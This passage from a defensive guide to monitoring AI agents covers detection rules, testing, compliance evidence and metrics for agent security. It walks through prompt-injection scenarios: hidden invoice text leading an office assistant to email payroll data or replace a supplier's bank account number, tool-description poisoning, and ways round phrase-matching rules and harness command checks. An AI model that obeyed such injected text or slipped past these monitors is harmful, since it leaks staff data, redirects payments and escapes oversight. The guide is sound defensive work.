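The gap in the injection rule is harder to fix. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) points out that destination controls can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved destination, but not from "oversharing with an approved one". If a supplier is on the allowed list, the rule lets the assistant email it the payroll file, and an attacker who has taken over the supplier's mailbox would receive the file.

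*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a more precise policy, which checks whether each recipient may read the data being sent. The supplier could then receive its own purchase order but not the payroll file. Priya's firm would have to record who may read each type of file, which is a lot of work for a small office, but it could start with payroll and bank details.

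The injection rule also relies on the harness recognising every way to send data. CNCF warns that Prempti checks the command an agent declares, not what the resulting program does. If a coding agent writes a program and runs it, Prempti records those two steps but misses any files the program uploads. An agent that can run arbitrary code therefore also needs network limits outside the harness.

### Test the rule without relying on the model

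It is better to test the rule by sending the harmful tool calls directly through the harness, using fake data and test accounts. A tester could instead email the assistant a malicious invoice and wait for an alert, but this would not test the rule if the model ignored the hidden text.

| Rule | Should trigger | Should not trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Open an outside test invoice and a fake payroll file, then request an email to an unlisted address | Request an email to a listed supplier about its own invoice |
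| Tool | Change one word of a test tool's description, then call it | Call the tool with its approved description |
| Identity | Use a test token from another computer, then request a forbidden action from the right one | Make a normal request from the right computer |

The harmless tests matter because a rule that blocks everything would pass all the others. The tester should also confirm that the alert reached its owner and that the email server has no record of the held message.

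Paduraru and colleagues recommend storing the inputs, tool responses and random settings of a failed test so that a team can repeat it after changing a prompt, policy or service. Their framework is a plan, and they report no experiments showing that it works. However, part of it is already ordinary practice. For example, Splunk supplies its prompt injection rule with a recorded dataset that customers can replay to check that the rule still triggers.

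These tests don't measure how often hidden text fools the model. Measuring that requires a separate test with many attempts.

### File the result as evidence

The injection rule can provide evidence for AC-4, on information flow, once the firm has written the rule into its policy. The tool rule fits CM-3, on change control, and the identity rule fits AC-6, on least privilege. A record for the injection rule might look like this, with invented values:

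| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Clause | AC-4, with the firm's own policy on agents |
| Rule | private-data-out, version 3 |
| Tested with | Harness version 3.2, fake payroll data |
| Expected | 10 messages held, 10 allowed |
| Result | 10 held, 10 allowed |
| Alert | Reached the analyst on duty in two minutes |
| Owner | Head of IT |
| Next test | After any harness change, and within three months |

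An auditor can repeat this test and get the same result, as she could with the account lockout at the sheriff's office. NIST's two possible findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", work here because ordinary software enforces the rule. The firm can also file the record under MEASURE 2.7 as a documented security evaluation.

The record should state what the rule misses. Otherwise, a manager could read "AC-4 satisfied" as proof that the assistant can't leak anything.

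### An attack that passes all three rules

None of the three rules would stop an invoice that makes Priya's assistant replace a supplier's bank account number in the payments spreadsheet. In this attack, no private data leaves the firm, every tool has its approved description, and the assistant uses its own token on its own server for an action the task allows.

Palumbo and colleagues say FORGE's guarantee does not cover such cases, because FORGE allows any action its policy permits. Fatouros and colleagues also leave attacks within an agent's permissions to other defences, such as injection detectors and human review.

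The firm can go back to the first step and name the new harmful action, which is putting an unverified account number into a payment. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a similar check for a shopping agent. When the agent adds an item to a cart, the policy requires the product number to come from the matching line of the customer's order history, so a valid number from somewhere else isn't enough. Priya's firm could likewise require every account number to come from a supplier record that a person has verified. If a supplier changed banks, someone would call a number already on file to confirm the change, then update the record.

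Some harm can't be expressed as a condition for a rule to check. If Priya asks the assistant to compare three quotes for new computers, hidden text in one quote could make the assistant recommend that quote. The assistant's only action is to answer her question, and the log doesn't show what it would have answered without the hidden text. For a large purchase, Priya should read the quotes herself.

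### Security and lost usefulness

The injection rule is a simple form of information-flow control, which limits where data can go and what it can influence. *SPA* (2026) explains the usual method, in which each piece of data has one label for how secret it is and another for how trustworthy it is. Everything the agent reads contributes to the labels on its whole context, and the system checks those labels before each tool call.

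The labels can soon stop an agent from doing useful work. After the assistant reads one stranger's invoice, its whole context counts as untrusted, so it can't use any tool that requires trusted input. *Optimizing Agent Planning* describes a workaround in which one model plans the task without seeing untrusted text and another reads that text. This suits tasks with predictable steps, but it is harder to use when Priya wants to know why an invoice is so high, because the next step depends on the invoice's contents.

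Palumbo and colleagues compared FORGE with information-flow control on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks that includes prompt injection attacks. Attacks succeeded about as often against both defences, with differences no larger than those between repeated runs, but the agent remained substantially more useful with FORGE. This is a strong argument for writing specific policies, although the team tested its own system, and an office's tasks are less predictable than a benchmark's.

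Specific policies also create more chances for mistakes. *SPA* warns that the protection they give depends on someone writing each tool's policy correctly and completely. In *Environment Steering*, a model drafted the policies and people checked them by hand. A firm could do this for an assistant with 12 tools, but checking policies for 300 servers would be a full-time job.

Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent is competitive with model-based judges, classifiers and other guardrails on four benchmarks. It also adds far less delay to each call because the check uses no model. Two of the three authors are affiliated with a company, Sponsio Labs, so an independent test would be valuable. Their logic can express follow-up duties, such as sending a receipt after a refund, which they say FORGE's policies can't.

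### What published rules already cover

A SOC doesn't have to start from nothing, but it would have to adapt the rules that vendors and open-source projects have published.

| Rule | Nearest published work | What a team would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* | Whether the session had read private data and outside content, and the task's allowed list |
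| Tool | Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* | A comparison of tool descriptions on remote servers |
| Identity | Microsoft's advice to give each agent its own identity and apply access conditions to it | The current task's permissions and end time |

Elastic's domain rule runs only on macOS. Its rule on sensitive files covers more systems, but on Linux it can detect file creation but not file reads. It also recognises AI tools from a list of program names, so it would miss a tool that isn't on the list.

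Four of the five detections in Splunk's *Suspicious MCP Activities* are hunting searches, which analysts run to look for leads. Only the fifth, the prompt injection rule, is meant to raise alerts by itself, and an attacker can avoid it by rewording a sentence because it matches phrases.

InnerWarden's *Agent Threat Rules* is an open collection of 71 rules in nine categories. The largest category has 22 rules and covers prompt injection, including jailbreaks and attacks in several languages. Another 11 rules cover tool poisoning. The rules could give a team ideas for tests, even if it prefers to alert on actions.

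Mooney's *MCP security risks*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, lists checking for changes to tool descriptions as a next step after the basic rules. It suggests looking for new instructions inside an "IMPORTANT" tag, which attackers often use. Comparing hashes of the descriptions is better because it catches any change in wording, though it also catches corrected typos. A team could use both methods and treat a changed description with such a tag as more urgent.

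### Measures a team can track

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with complete logs | Agents that send every required field, divided by all agents found | The team may not know about some agents |
| Time to revoke access | From the alert until every service refuses the agent's tokens | Someone may stop the clock when they click "revoke" |
| Tools with an owner and an approved hash | Approved tools, divided by all tools in use | An owner may have left the company |
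| Simulated attacks contained | Attacks stopped before any harm, divided by attacks tried | The team may repeat easy tests |
| Correct alerts | Alerts that revealed a real problem, divided by all alerts from the rule | A rule that rarely triggers can score well and miss most attacks |
| Rules switched off | Agents with at least one rule disabled, divided by all agents | Exceptions may never expire |

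A company can't accurately measure the share of its agents that send complete logs unless it has found all of them. Datadog found some of its own agents contacting model providers without going through the company's gateway. Suppose a company knows of 40 agents from its gateway, and 36 of them, or 90%, send complete logs. If a wider search finds 20 more agents with no logs, the share falls to 60%. Elastic recommends comparing the machines that have an agent installed with those that send records.

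To measure revocation time, Marek's company could give a harmless test agent three tokens and run a drill. If the cloud service refuses its token after four minutes, the repository after nine and the mail service after 55, the revocation time is 55 minutes. An average of 23 minutes would hide that an attacker could have read the support mailbox for almost an hour. The company can then shorten the life of the mail token and repeat the drill.

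These measures can also help a firm decide how much freedom to give an agent. Besides limits on tools, Bilal and colleagues want each level of autonomy to come with required evidence and a way to undo changes. Priya's firm could begin by letting the assistant only draft emails. The firm might let it send them after three months of complete logs and a drill in which someone revoked its access within ten minutes.
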